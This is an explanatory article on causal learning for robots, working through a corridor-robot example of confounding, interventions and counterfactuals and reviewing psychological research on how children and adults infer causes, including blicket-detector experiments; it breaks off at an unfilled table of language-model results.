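# Causal learning in robots and what human causal cognition and statistical causal inference offer it

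## Cause, correlation and intervention in a robot's world

Causal learning is the branch of robotics that studies how a robot can find out what its own actions change. It draws on psychology, where researchers have long studied how people work out what makes things happen, a skill that starts in infancy. It also draws on causal inference, a set of methods that statisticians and computer scientists developed for estimating the effect of a drug, a policy or any other deliberate change. Medicine and economics use these methods widely, but robotics adopted them late. In *The relevance of causation in robotics*, Hellström (2021) reviewed the field and found that causation underlies many of the problems roboticists work on, though their papers rarely mention it.

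A robot needs causal knowledge to choose between actions, because it has to predict how each one would change the world. Knowing which things usually occur together is not enough for that. Hellström gives the example of an ice-cream shop whose owner notices that sales rise on days when electricity use is high. Switching on every light in the shop would not sell more ice cream, because hot weather both brings in customers and makes the air conditioning work harder. Three variables are enough for a robot learning from a log of its own past trips to mistake correlation for causation in the same way.

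### A robot that slows for obstacles

Suppose a mobile robot makes deliveries along a corridor. For every trip, the log records whether obstacles stood in the way (O), whether the robot drove fast or slowly (S), and whether the trip drained a lot of battery (L). The robot usually slows down when it meets obstacles. Obstacles drain the battery at any speed, since the robot has to brake, swerve and accelerate again, and driving fast drains it because the motors draw more power. This is a simplified version of a set-up that *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) uses for a real navigation system. All the numbers below are invented.

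A **causal graph** is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The corridor's graph has three arrows: O → S, O → L and S → L. Missing arrows are also assumptions, so leaving out an arrow from L to O means assuming that a flat battery does not cause boxes to appear in the corridor.

A **structural causal model** is a causal graph plus, for each variable, a rule that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. For the corridor, let the noise be three random numbers, U_O, U_S and U_L, which fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance and independently of one another on every trip. The rules are then:

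- Obstacles are present if U_O is below 0.3, so on 30% of trips.
- In a clear corridor the robot goes fast if U_S is below 0.9. In an obstructed one it goes fast only if U_S is below 0.2.
- Drain is high if U_L is below a threshold: 0.2 for a fast trip in a clear corridor, 0.6 for fast and obstructed, 0.1 for slow and clear, 0.5 for slow and obstructed.

U_L stands for everything else that affects the battery, such as the load or the floor surface. A thousand trips under these rules come out, on average, like this:

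| Trip | Number | High drain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, clear | 630 | 126 | 20% |
| Fast, obstructed | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Slow, clear | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Slow, obstructed | 240 | 120 | 50% |

Slow trips had high drain less often than fast trips in both clear corridors (10% against 20%) and obstructed ones (50% against 60%). But when all trips are pooled, 162 of the 690 fast trips (23%) had high drain, against 127 of the 310 slow trips (41%). An engineer who saw only the pooled figures would tell the robot to drive fast. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, where a comparison points one way overall and the other way in every subgroup.

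### Setting the speed from outside

An **intervention**, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, do(S = fast) means that someone fixes the robot's speed at fast whatever lies ahead. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) contrasts this with conditioning, which selects the trips where the robot happened to go fast without changing how it behaved. In the structural causal model, intervening replaces the speed rule with the constant "fast" and keeps the other two rules. In the graph, it deletes the arrow from O to S.

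The same textbook uses this to derive a way to predict the result of an intervention without carrying it out. P denotes probabilities in the ordinary system, and P* denotes probabilities after the intervention.

1. Obstacles appear as often as before, because the speed rule had no part in placing them: P*(O) = P(O).
2. The battery responds to speed and obstacles as before, because nobody has touched its rule: P*(L | S, O) = P(L | S, O).
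3. Speed no longer depends on obstacles, so knowing the speed gives no information about them: P*(O | S) = P*(O) = P(O).

Averaging over the two obstacle conditions then gives

P(L | do(S)) = Σ_O P*(L | S, O) P*(O | S) = Σ_O P(L | S, O) P(O).

This is the **adjustment formula**. Everything on its right-hand side comes from ordinary records. For the corridor:

- do(fast): 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32
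- do(slow): 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.22

So fixing the speed at fast would produce high drain on 32% of trips and fixing it at slow would produce it on 22%, whereas in the raw log high drain was more common on slow trips.

The reversal comes entirely from the weights. The raw comparison also averages over obstacles, but it weights them by P(O | S), the share of obstructed trips among those the robot made at that speed. Only 9% of the fast trips were obstructed, against 77% of the slow ones. The robot mostly went fast when the corridor was clear, which made speed look beneficial. Obstacles are a **confounder** here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Hot weather was the confounder in the ice-cream shop example. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a similar medical case with 700 patients. The raw figures favour not taking the drug,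 but adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83% with the drug and 78% without it.

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Suppose that in a different building, a slow robot attracts curious people who stop in front of it, so the arrow runs from speed to obstacles. That building could produce exactly the same table. But no arrow enters S, so an intervention has nothing to cut, and the raw figures of 23% and 41% are the correct predictions for do(fast) and do(slow). Driving fast really would save battery because it keeps people out of the way, and adjusting for obstacles would remove that benefit from the estimate. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make this point with a drug that acts partly by changing blood pressure. In both cases the records are identical and the right decision depends on the direction of one arrow, which can't be determined from the table.

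Even with the right graph, a dataset may not contain the cases the formula needs. The **support** of a dataset is the range of situations and actions it contains. The corridor log has only 60 fast, obstructed trips, and the figure of 0.6 comes from those alone. If the robot had always braked for obstacles, the log would contain no such trips, however many records it held.

The confounder may also be missing from the log. *CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) simulates such a case, in which a hidden magnet interferes with an inspection robot as it crosses a grid. Sometimes other variables can stand in for the missing one. Under the backdoor criterion, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if the action affects none of them and they block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. Robots have an advantage over doctors here, because engineers can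 log whatever goes into the controller. If the corridor robot slows only in response to its range sensor, then adjusting for the sensor reading works even when nobody recorded the obstacles themselves. The support problem remains, though, because a controller that always picks the same speed for the same reading provides no other speed to compare at that reading.

### Three kinds of question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do notation, sorts causal questions into three kinds in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*.

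The first kind of question is about which things occur together, such as how likely high drain is on a trip where the robot was going fast. The answer, 23%, comes directly from the log. The second kind is about the effects of acting, such as how likely high drain is if someone sets the speed to fast. The answer is 32%, and getting it took either an experiment or the log together with the graph.

The third kind of question is about a **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened in this same situation had one thing been different. For example, if the robot drove fast through an obstructed corridor this morning and the battery drained badly, would it also have drained badly had the robot gone slowly? The chance is 83%, not the 50% in the table, which describes slow, obstructed trips in general and ignores what is known about this one. High drain on a fast, obstructed trip means that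 U_L was below 0.6. With the same noise and obstacles but a slow speed, drain is high if U_L is below 0.5. Given that U_L was below 0.6, the chance of that is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, so slowing down would have prevented the high drain about one time in six.

That answer depends on the exact form of the battery rule. If drain on slow, obstructed trips were instead high when U_L is above 0.5, half of those trips would still have high drain, so the log and the results of every experiment on the robot's speed would look the same. But driving slowly this morning would then have led to high drain only if U_L lay between 0.5 and 0.6, a chance of 17%. An engineer would probably prefer the original rule, reasoning that a heavy load increases drain at any speed. That preference comes from knowledge of motors and loads, which trial runs at different speeds cannot replace.

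*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is the normal situation. Observational data are almost never enough to answer questions about the effects of acting, and experimental data are almost never enough to answer counterfactual questions. "Almost never" here means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception is zero. Such questions can still be answered with added assumptions. The adjustment formula could give the effect of an intervention from the log because the graph supplied those assumptions.

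They also give a medical example in which all three answers differ. Among patients who took a certain drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. If everybody took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved only about 2%. The doctors in the example were prescribing well, mostly to people the drug could help. A do() figure for one fixed action is little help in predicting the results of an agent that observes before it decides, as a robot with sensors does.

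### Where the graph comes from

So far the graph has been given. **Causal discovery** means inferring the causal graph from data, and many of its methods look for independences. Suppose obstacles affected the battery only by slowing the robot down, O → S → L. Then obstructed and clear trips at the same speed would have the same drain, and a statistical test on the log could detect that. But the reversed chain L → S → O implies the same independence, and so does a graph in which speed affects both of the others. These three graphs form a **Markov equivalence class**, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences and so cannot be distinguished by them. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, start from this limit, that observational data generally identify only a class of graphs. The problem is worse in the full corridor example, where all three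 variables are linked to each other and there are no independences to find. All six ways of drawing its three arrows without a loop fit the log equally well.

Discovery from independences also needs **faithfulness**, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Driving fast uses more motor power, but it also shortens the trip, so the robot's computers and sensors run for less time. If these two effects on battery drain cancelled exactly, speed and drain would look unrelated in the log even though speed affects drain. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would then delete an arrow that belongs in the graph.

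### How most robots learn today

Most robots that learn don't use causal methods. They learn a **policy**, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does and is usually a neural network. A robot arm's policy might take in a camera image and output the next second of joint movements. The usual way to train a policy is **imitation learning**, in which it learns to reproduce the actions in expert demonstrations. For example, a person steers the arm by remote control to fold a towel many times, and the network learns to output the same movements when it receives similar images.

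The leading systems do this on a large scale. A **vision-language-action model** is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into robot actions. Developers take a network trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. According to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, mostly demonstrations by remote control, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 added 20,000 hours of video of people, filmed from their own point of view. Some developers then improve the policy by reinforcement learning, which trains it on the robot's own attempts and their results, but further imitation on the target robot remains the default. Google's Gemini 4 models, from autumn 2026, instead control robot arms by writing and running code.

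In the survey's notation, a policy is π(A | o), the probability of a run of actions A given an observation o. Training by imitation therefore means answering a question of the first kind: which actions went with images like this one in the demonstrations? A policy can lower its training error just as well by relying on a cue that accompanied the expert's action without causing it as by relying on the cue the expert was responding to. Researchers call reliance on the non-causal cue **causal confusion**. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, some of the models ignored the instruction and carried out the task that matched the camera. SmolVLA, one of the smallest models, did not make this error, so the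 flaw depends on the model as well as on the data.

Such a policy can look excellent until conditions change. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known models, both above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark, fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. That result alone does not show which cues the models were using, since they may have memorised movements. The corridor robot shows the causal version of the problem. "Fast trips drain less" is a good forecast as long as the robot keeps slowing for obstacles, but it fails when someone acts on it.

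Some developers add a **world model**, a learned model that predicts the results of an action, such as what the camera will see if the gripper closes now. Of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, only two predict future observations. A world model at least addresses a question of the second kind, about acting, but it can still inherit the error in its data. One that learned from the corridor log without the obstacle column would predict high drain on 23% of fast trips, but fixing the speed at fast would produce high drain on 32%.

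## How people infer causes from limited evidence

People often learn what causes what from a few examples, while robot policies can train on thousands of hours of demonstrations and still rely on the wrong cue. Neither can observe causation itself, only events that occur together or one after another. Psychologists' accounts of how people infer causes from these events differ mainly in how much they assume a learner already believes about causes.

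### Learning by association

The oldest of these accounts treats causal learning as conditioning, the process by which a dog comes to expect food when a bell rings. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published its standard equation in 1972, and other psychologists later applied it to people's causal judgements. Each cue has a weight that measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. On every trial the learner adds up the weights of the cues that are present, compares the total with what happened, and adjusts each of those weights:

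change in weight = learning rate × (outcome − total weight of the cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a lamp always comes on after someone presses a red button, so red's weight climbs towards 1. They then press the red button and a blue one together, and the lamp comes on again. Red already predicts this, so the error is close to zero and blue gains almost no weight. People similarly rate the second cue as less predictive than the first, an effect psychologists call blocking.

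*Causal Learning and Inference as a Rational Process* (Holyoak and Cheng, 2011) reviews findings that the equation cannot explain. If people first see both buttons pressed together and then the red one alone, they lower their rating of blue, but the equation changes only the weights of cues that are present. Some later associative models fixed this, but the direction of causation is harder for them. The psychologist Michael Waldmann showed two groups the same cues and outcomes, but told one group that the cues caused the outcome and the other that the outcome caused the cues. Only the first group showed blocking. This is reasonable, because if a disease causes both a fever and a rash, learning that fever signals the disease is no reason to doubt that the rash does too. The equation doesn't distinguish causes from effects, so it gives both groups the same weights.

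### Contingency and causal power

With one cue and enough trials, the Rescorla-Wagner weight usually settles at a simple statistic, **delta-P**:

ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

Here e is the effect and c is the candidate cause. If the lamp comes on in 90% of trials with a button press and 60% of trials without one, delta-P is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, distinguishes this kind of covariation from the power of a cause to produce its effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary experiments in which mice are injected with a chemical. In the first, 30 of 60 untreated mice express a gene, compared with 36 of 60 injected mice. In the second, 54 of 60 untreated mice express it, compared with all 60 injected mice. Delta-P is 0.1 in both experiments. But the first chemical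 seems to have affected only 6 of the 30 mice that would not otherwise have expressed the gene, while the second seems to have affected all 6 such mice.

Cheng's power PC theory proposes that people estimate **causal power**, the probability that a cause would produce the effect if it acted alone. For the lamp, let w be the button's power and b the probability that something else turns the lamp on. Without the button, the lamp comes on with probability b. With the button, it stays off only if the button and everything else both fail, which has probability (1 − b)(1 − w). So P(e | c) = b + w(1 − b), delta-P is w(1 − b), and dividing by 1 − b leaves w:

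power = ΔP / (1 − P(e | not c))

For the lamp this is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. In 60 of every 100 trials the lamp would have come on anyway, so the button could make no difference. Dividing by 0.4 excludes those trials and leaves the other 40, in which the button turned the lamp on 30 times. If the lamp always came on without the button, the formula would give 0 / 0, which is correct because the trials hold no information about the button, but ΔP would be 0, which would wrongly suggest that the button does nothing. For a cause that prevents an effect, only trials where the effect would otherwise occur count, so power is −ΔP / P(e | not c).

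The division depends on several assumptions. The button and the other causes must not affect each other's power to light the lamp. The other causes can turn the lamp on but not off, the button's power doesn't depend on how often people press it, and the lamp never comes on without a cause. People must also press the button at times unrelated to the other causes, which rules out confounding. The corridor robot's log breaks this last condition. Applied to the raw figures, the formula gives fast driving a power of 0.43 to prevent high battery drain, when fast driving actually increases drain.

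The formula also assumes that the button never turns the lamp off. Suppose it turned the lamp off in 10 of the 60 trials where the lamp would otherwise have been on, and turned it on in the other 40. The lamp would still be on in 90 of the 100 trials, but the button's power would be 1, not 0.75. As Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out, causal power is the answer to a counterfactual question: in a case where both cause and effect were absent, would the cause have produced the effect? Frequencies alone are not enough to answer it, as with the robot's battery on one particular morning.

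Marc Buehner and Cheng tested whether people's judgements follow delta-P or power by showing them 15 combinations of frequencies, with 16 trials for each. The ratings correlated 0.89 with delta-P and 0.88 with power, so the experiment did not separate the two. People also gave positive ratings to causes that made no difference, especially when the effect was common, although both measures are zero for such causes. In *From Covariation to Causation*, Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) answered critics who had used these results against the causal power theory. When they asked a less ambiguous question, the answers came close to causal power. Part of the earlier disagreement probably came from how participants understood the question.

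### Seeing a value and setting it

Causal power deals with one cause and one effect, and the learner already knows which is which. For larger problems, Alison Gopnik, Clark Glymour and colleagues proposed that people, including young children, think in **causal Bayes nets**, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. There is good experimental evidence that people use such graphs to predict the results of actions, but much less that they find the graphs by tracking which variables are independent, as many causal discovery algorithms do.

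Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested how people use a causal graph. In one experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan (a common cause), and half that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan (a chain). Both groups then saw the same 20 animals. Eight had high levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels of all three, and four had a mix. The students estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan if a doctor found that their sonin was high, and how many would if the doctor raised it with an injection. They made the same two estimates for sonin that the doctor found to be normal and sonin that the doctor lowered.

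On the common-cause graph, finding high sonin suggests high pixin and therefore high xanthan. Raising sonin by injection does not change pixin, which is high in half of the animals, so the correct answer falls to 10. On the chain, raising sonin raises xanthan, and the answer is the same whether sonin is found to be high or is raised by injection. The students' average estimates are below, with the correct answers in brackets.

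| Graph | Sonin found high | Sonin raised | Sonin found normal | Sonin lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 14.8 (16) | 9.0 (10) | 3.3 (4) | 6.3 (10) |
| Chain | 13.7 (16) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 3.1 (4) |

The students had only watched, yet they predicted the results of interventions they had never seen, and their predictions depended on the graph. Associations learned from the 20 animals would not explain the difference between the two groups, because they would be the same for both. An earlier experiment with 50 students and five substances gave a similar result. The average estimate was 17.4 when the doctor found a high level and 8.5 when the doctor caused one, and the right answers were 20 and 10. The standard deviation of the 8.5 was 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, however, so some students were probably a long way from 10. Students also did worse when the doctor lowered a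 substance. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that the students had trouble imagining a normal level going down.

These students received the graph from the experimenters. Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to infer a graph themselves. The students played engineers testing a rocket, or chemists making a perfume. In the rocket version, temperature affected pressure and pressure affected the launch. The students watched 50 tests in one task and ran 50 in the other, setting one variable each time. They then chose between five graphs.

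After watching, the students strongly favoured a graph in which temperature and pressure are unrelated and affect the launch separately. The tests contradicted this, because pressure was high in 20 of the 25 high-temperature tests and in none of the other 25. After intervening, students chose the correct chain most often, but the spread of answers did not differ significantly from random guessing among the five graphs. Intervening did make students more aware that, under the chain, temperature makes no further difference to the chance of a launch once the pressure is known. Of the 33 students, 19 judged this correctly after intervening, against 8 after watching. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found much the same in 2003 with several kinds of graph. People who only watched learned a little, and people who could intervene did somewhat better but were still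 far from ideal.

### Whether a link exists and how strong it is

Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that delta-P and causal power both measure how strong a link is, while people often want to know whether there is a link at all. Their account is Bayesian, meaning that the learner compares hypotheses by how well each one predicts the data. One hypothesis is a graph with an arrow from the candidate cause to the effect, and the other is a graph without it. Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so the calculation averages over all possible values. The result, which they call **causal support**, is

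support = log [ P(data | link) / P(data | no link) ]

Suppose the lamp came on in 9 of 10 trials with the button and 6 of 10 without. If every strength is equally likely beforehand, the ratio inside the brackets is about 3, which is weak evidence for a link. With 90 of 100 and 60 of 100, the ratio is about 95,000, although causal power is 0.75 in both cases.

In an experiment described by Holyoak and Cheng, people's confidence in a causal link depended more on how strong the cause looked than on the number of cases. Eight cases that suggested a strong cause could persuade them more than 64 that suggested a weaker one, whereas causal support gave the opposite ranking. People seem to expect effects to have few, strong causes. If this is usually true, a few clear cases are enough to infer a link.

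A Bayesian learner can combine causes using either the additive rule behind delta-P or Cheng's rule. Holyoak and Cheng report that Cheng's rule was much more successful in a direct comparison, and that models using it fitted 17 earlier experiments with a correlation of up to 0.96. Cheng is not a neutral judge of her own rule, but David Shanks, a critic of her power theory, had helped compile those experiments for a separate meta-analysis.

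### Cues that make a few cases enough

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to choose between causal graphs using frequencies alone. They assume that causes do not come after their effects, which rules out many arrows, and they also use the delay between events. In *Causal induction in time* (Gong, 2023), people watched or triggered events in real time and worked out which ones produced or prevented others, including loops where two events cause each other. People favour causes whose effects follow after a short, predictable and expected delay. Participants were slightly less accurate than an ideal algorithm that considers every possible explanation of every event. People consider only a few events close together in time and a few possible links, which takes far less computation.

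Closeness in time can mislead people about causes. In *Contingency and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction*, Buehner and McGregor set up a continuous stream of events in which one cause produced the effect more often and another produced it sooner, so anyone who judged by delay alone would pick the weaker cause.

People also use contact to infer causes. When one ball rolls into another and the second moves off at once, most people feel they have seen the collision cause the movement, even after a single example. This sensitivity appears in infancy, according to the review *Perception Versus Knowledge of Cause and Effect in Children*. Older children can still make mistakes when reasoning about physical causes, and the review suggests that they may have difficulty combining what they perceive with what they know.

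Knowledge of mechanisms lets people dismiss even regular correlations as non-causal. Roosters crow before every sunrise, but people don't think the crowing causes it, because they don't believe a small animal can move the sun. Knowing a mechanism also helps people think of new things to try. *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024) gives the example of a front door that won't open. Someone with only a rough idea of how locks work will still try another key, jiggle the doorknob or perhaps use a bent paperclip, but won't try things that have no bearing on the lock.

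People also have beliefs about the kind of rule that connects causes to effects, and they can carry these beliefs from one setting to another. Holyoak and Cheng describe a study in which people learned that bacon and eggs each caused a moderate allergic reaction. Some then learned that eating both caused a strong reaction, and others that it caused only a moderate one. Later, everyone learned that cheese caused a moderate reaction, with or without nuts. People who had seen the effects of bacon and eggs add up were more confident that nuts were harmless, because harmful nuts should have made the reaction worse. The others had less reason to rule nuts out. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues found over five studies that the conclusions both adults and 4-year-olds draw from the same few events depend on how common they believe causes to be and whether they expect a cause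 to work every time.

### What infants and children can do

Even infants interpret events as having causes when they can't see the cause. Gopnik and Wellman review evidence that children between 16 months and 4 years learn causal structure from statistics, from their own actions and from watching other people. By 24 months, for example, children can learn a causal relation by watching someone else act.

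The psychologist Laura Schulz showed 4-year-olds and adults two objects that moved at the same time without touching. When someone moved object B by hand and A stayed still, both groups concluded that A had been moving B. When B moved by itself and A stayed still, their answers were no better than chance. The movements were the same in both versions, so the children were using the fact that a person had set B's position from outside.

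Goddu and Gopnik describe development as a gradual separation of causal knowledge from the learner's own actions. Many animals learn what their own actions do, as when a dog barks to be let out, but far fewer learn much from the actions of others, as human infants constantly do. Children begin to reason about causes that involve no agent, such as wind shaking fruit off a tree, only after about age four. In this scheme, reinforcement learning is a form of causal understanding because it links actions to results, but it covers only the learner's own actions. Associative learning gives predictions without causal knowledge.

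### Where people go wrong

People also make judgments that contradict their own causal graphs. Suppose a virus causes both a cough and a rash, and neither symptom affects the other. If a patient definitely has the virus, the absence of a rash should not change the probability of a cough, but people often judge a cough less likely. Holyoak and Cheng defend this mistake by suggesting that when an expected effect doesn't appear, people may suspect that something is wrong with their model, for example that the virus is unusually weak in this patient. Changing the graph for that reason would be sensible, but the judgment is still an error if the original graph is correct. Others attribute such errors to the limits of mental computation.

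Other mistakes come from confusing what people saw with what they did. In Lagnado and Sloman's rocket task, pressure was never high at low temperature unless a student had set it high. When asked how likely high pressure was at low temperature, the students gave roughly the frequency they had observed, including the cases they had produced themselves, although the correct answer was zero. They may have thought the question was about how often the two had occurred together, but a robot that logs its own interventions without labelling them would make the same error.

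Beliefs about causes can change how people perceive time, which they use as evidence when judging causes. In one experiment that Holyoak and Cheng describe, people experienced the interval between a key press and a later event as shorter when the key press caused the event.

### What a robot's sensors already provide

Some of these cues are more reliable for a robot than for a person. Its clock runs at the same rate whether or not it believes it caused something, and its logs can store exact frequencies for years. Force and touch sensors detect contact directly, although many robots have them only in the gripper or not at all. The controller also records every command, so the robot can tell the changes that followed from its own commands from those it only observed. The students in the rocket task failed to keep these two kinds of change separate.

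Time order would greatly help the corridor robot. In a table with one row per trip, all six ways of drawing the three arrows fit equally well. But if the log timestamps each reading, and the range sensor detects an obstacle before the wheels slow down and the battery drain rises after that, the order rules out five of the six. In the building where a slow robot attracts curious people, the first two events would be reversed. Inferring causes this way only works if the timestamps are accurate. A camera image may reach the log later than a wheel reading from the same moment, which can make a cause appear to follow its effect. Timing also cannot exclude a hidden common cause that came before all three events.

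People enter a new setting with beliefs from earlier experience about the mechanisms at work, whether the effects of different causes add up, and whether a cause produces its effect every time. Sensors don't measure any of this, so a robot has to get these beliefs from its designers, its training data or its own experiments.

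## How people learn causes by acting, and robots built to do the same

To study how people run their own experiments, psychologists often give them an unfamiliar machine. The **blicket detector**, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000, is a box that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look like any other object, so people can identify them only by seeing whether they activate the box.

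Children can learn causes by acting from an early age. According to Goddu and Gopnik, 19- to 24-month-olds who want music to play pick the block that earlier made a difference to whether it played. Three- and four-year-olds assume at first that a block has to touch the music box to work, but they quickly give up that belief when they see blocks work from a distance. Children also invent tests. When two beads are stuck together and only one of them might work, some children from the age of four turn the pair round to try each end. Even 11-month-olds seem to test objects that surprise them. Those who had seen a ball apparently pass through a solid wall tended to bang the ball, and those who had seen a toy car float in mid-air tended to drop the car.

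### Where children do better than adults

The box can follow an OR rule, where any one blicket sets it off, or an AND rule, where it takes two blickets together. A microwave oven follows an AND rule, since it must be plugged in and someone must press its button. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how well 32 children aged four and five and 138 adults learned the two rules.

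The experimenter first showed each person how the box responded to three objects. In the AND version, no object set off the box alone, but one particular pair did. In the OR version, single objects set it off. Everyone then saw the same events with three new objects, D, E and F. Neither D nor E set off the box alone, but D and F together did. If the rule is OR, only F is a blicket. If it is AND, D and F both are, and E might be.

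After the AND training, 63% of the children and 22% of the adults called D a blicket in the first round. After the OR training, the two age groups gave similar answers. The children in the AND group were also more likely to call E a blicket (44% against 5%). This is reasonable because under an AND rule an object that fails alone may still be a blicket, and four of the other five objects were blickets.

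Lucas and colleagues attribute the gap to what each group believed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that an adult thinks there is a 5% chance that a machine of this kind needs pairs, and a child thinks there is a 30% chance. If the training events are ten times as likely when such machines need pairs, the adult should move to 34% and the child to 81%. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but only the child would call D a blicket. The adults' belief works well for most everyday causes, which act singly.

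The comparison has weaknesses. Only 16 children were in the AND group, and an experimenter tested them one at a time, whereas the adults wrote their answers on paper during a lecture. But *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same pattern among low-income families in Peru and low-income children in the United States.

### Letting children explore

In those experiments, an adult chose the evidence. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual blicket detector with three objects. Some had first watched a video of one AND machine and one OR machine, while the others had seen demonstrations that left the rules unclear. The children could then take as long as they liked to work out how a new machine operated.

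On average, the children lit up the machine within 24 seconds, but they kept testing for about three minutes in total. Among children who had seen both rules, 71% produced enough evidence to determine which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Knowing what kinds of rule to expect improved the children's experiments more than their answers. Only children with an OR machine became clearly better at naming the blickets.

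Kosoy and colleagues also wrote programs that always chose efficient tests and needed between 3.5 and 4 on average. The children ran more tests and often repeated them. About two-thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and some seemed to be checking whether the machine worked every time. The programs never made these checks because their list of possible explanations included neither order nor chance. The extra tests were unnecessary on this machine, but neither a child nor a robot in a new building could know that in advance.

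### How much a test can reveal

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measure a test by its **information gain**, which is how far it shortens the list of explanations that still fit:

information gain = log₂ (explanations before the test / explanations after it)

A test that halves the list yields 1 bit. Their machine has four objects, two of which are causes, and follows an AND or an OR rule. There are six ways to pick two objects out of four, and each can go with either rule, which makes 12 explanations. (Samiei and colleagues allow for any number of causes, so their own list has 32.)

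Suppose a person tests object A alone. The machine lights up only if the rule is OR and A is a cause, which is true in 3 of the 12 explanations. If it lights up, the information gain is log₂(12/3) = 2 bits. If it stays dark, 9 explanations remain and the gain is log₂(12/9) = 0.42 bits. The average gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 = 0.81 bits.

Now suppose the person tests A and B together. Under the OR rule, the machine lights up for five of the six possible pairs of causes, all except C and D. Under the AND rule, it lights up only if the causes are A and B. It therefore lights up in 6 of the 12 cases, and the person gains 1 bit whether or not it does.

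The best first test depends on what the person already believes about the rule. The table gives the average gain in bits.

| Objects on the machine | Either rule possible | Sure it is OR | Sure it is AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Three | 0.81 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who is sure of an OR rule will test objects one at a time. If the rule is AND, every test fails. When two of four objects are causes, three failures show that the rule is AND, because any pair of causes must include at least one of the three objects tested, but all six pairs are still possible. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, illustrate this with a lamp that needs two good batteries. The lamp stays dark with any single battery, good or bad, so testing batteries one at a time can't show which are good.

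A tester who started with the 12 possible explanations and chose tests well could always find the right one within four tests. The adults in Samiei and colleagues' experiment averaged 9.6 tests under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule, but their task was harder because they learned about the two possible rules only after they had stopped testing.

### Choosing a test and seeing its result

Samiei and colleagues ran that experiment to find out whether adults still struggle with AND rules when they can choose their own tests. They recruited 306 adults online, aged 22 to 35, and split them into three equal groups. Active participants tested any combination they liked and stopped when they were ready. Watchers each saw the tests and results of one active participant. Proposers thought up their own tests but saw the results of a matched active participant's tests. In each group, 51 people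 had an AND machine and 51 had an OR machine.

Afterwards everyone named the causal objects and then chose between the two rules. An answer about the objects counted only if it was exactly right. These are the scores for the AND machine:

| Group | Objects exactly right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Watched someone else's tests | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposed tests but got someone else's results | 0.12 | 0.57 |

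Active participants also did best with the OR machine, although the groups were closer there. With 51 people in each group, the 0.24 difference between choosing and watching is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 0.13 difference in naming the rule could be. So the adults' trouble with AND rules in earlier studies came at least partly from having no control over the evidence.

What a person learns from a test depends on which explanations they are still considering. Suppose someone watching another person test a machine has narrowed the causes down to A with B or A with C, under an AND rule. Testing A with B would settle the question. If the other person tests C with D instead, the machine stays dark, as both explanations predict, and the watcher learns nothing. The other person may have had a good reason for that test if they were trying to distinguish between different explanations.

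The proposers did much worse than the watchers, although both groups received results from active participants. Their score of 0.12 is no better than picking two objects at random, which would succeed one time in six. Proposing tests seems to have hurt performance when the results came from other tests. One possible reason is that a person who proposes the right pair may reject it after seeing a failure that came from a different pair.

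### Language models with the same machine

Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the same task as text. Each model had 24 attempts with each rule, and an attempt succeeded only if the model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
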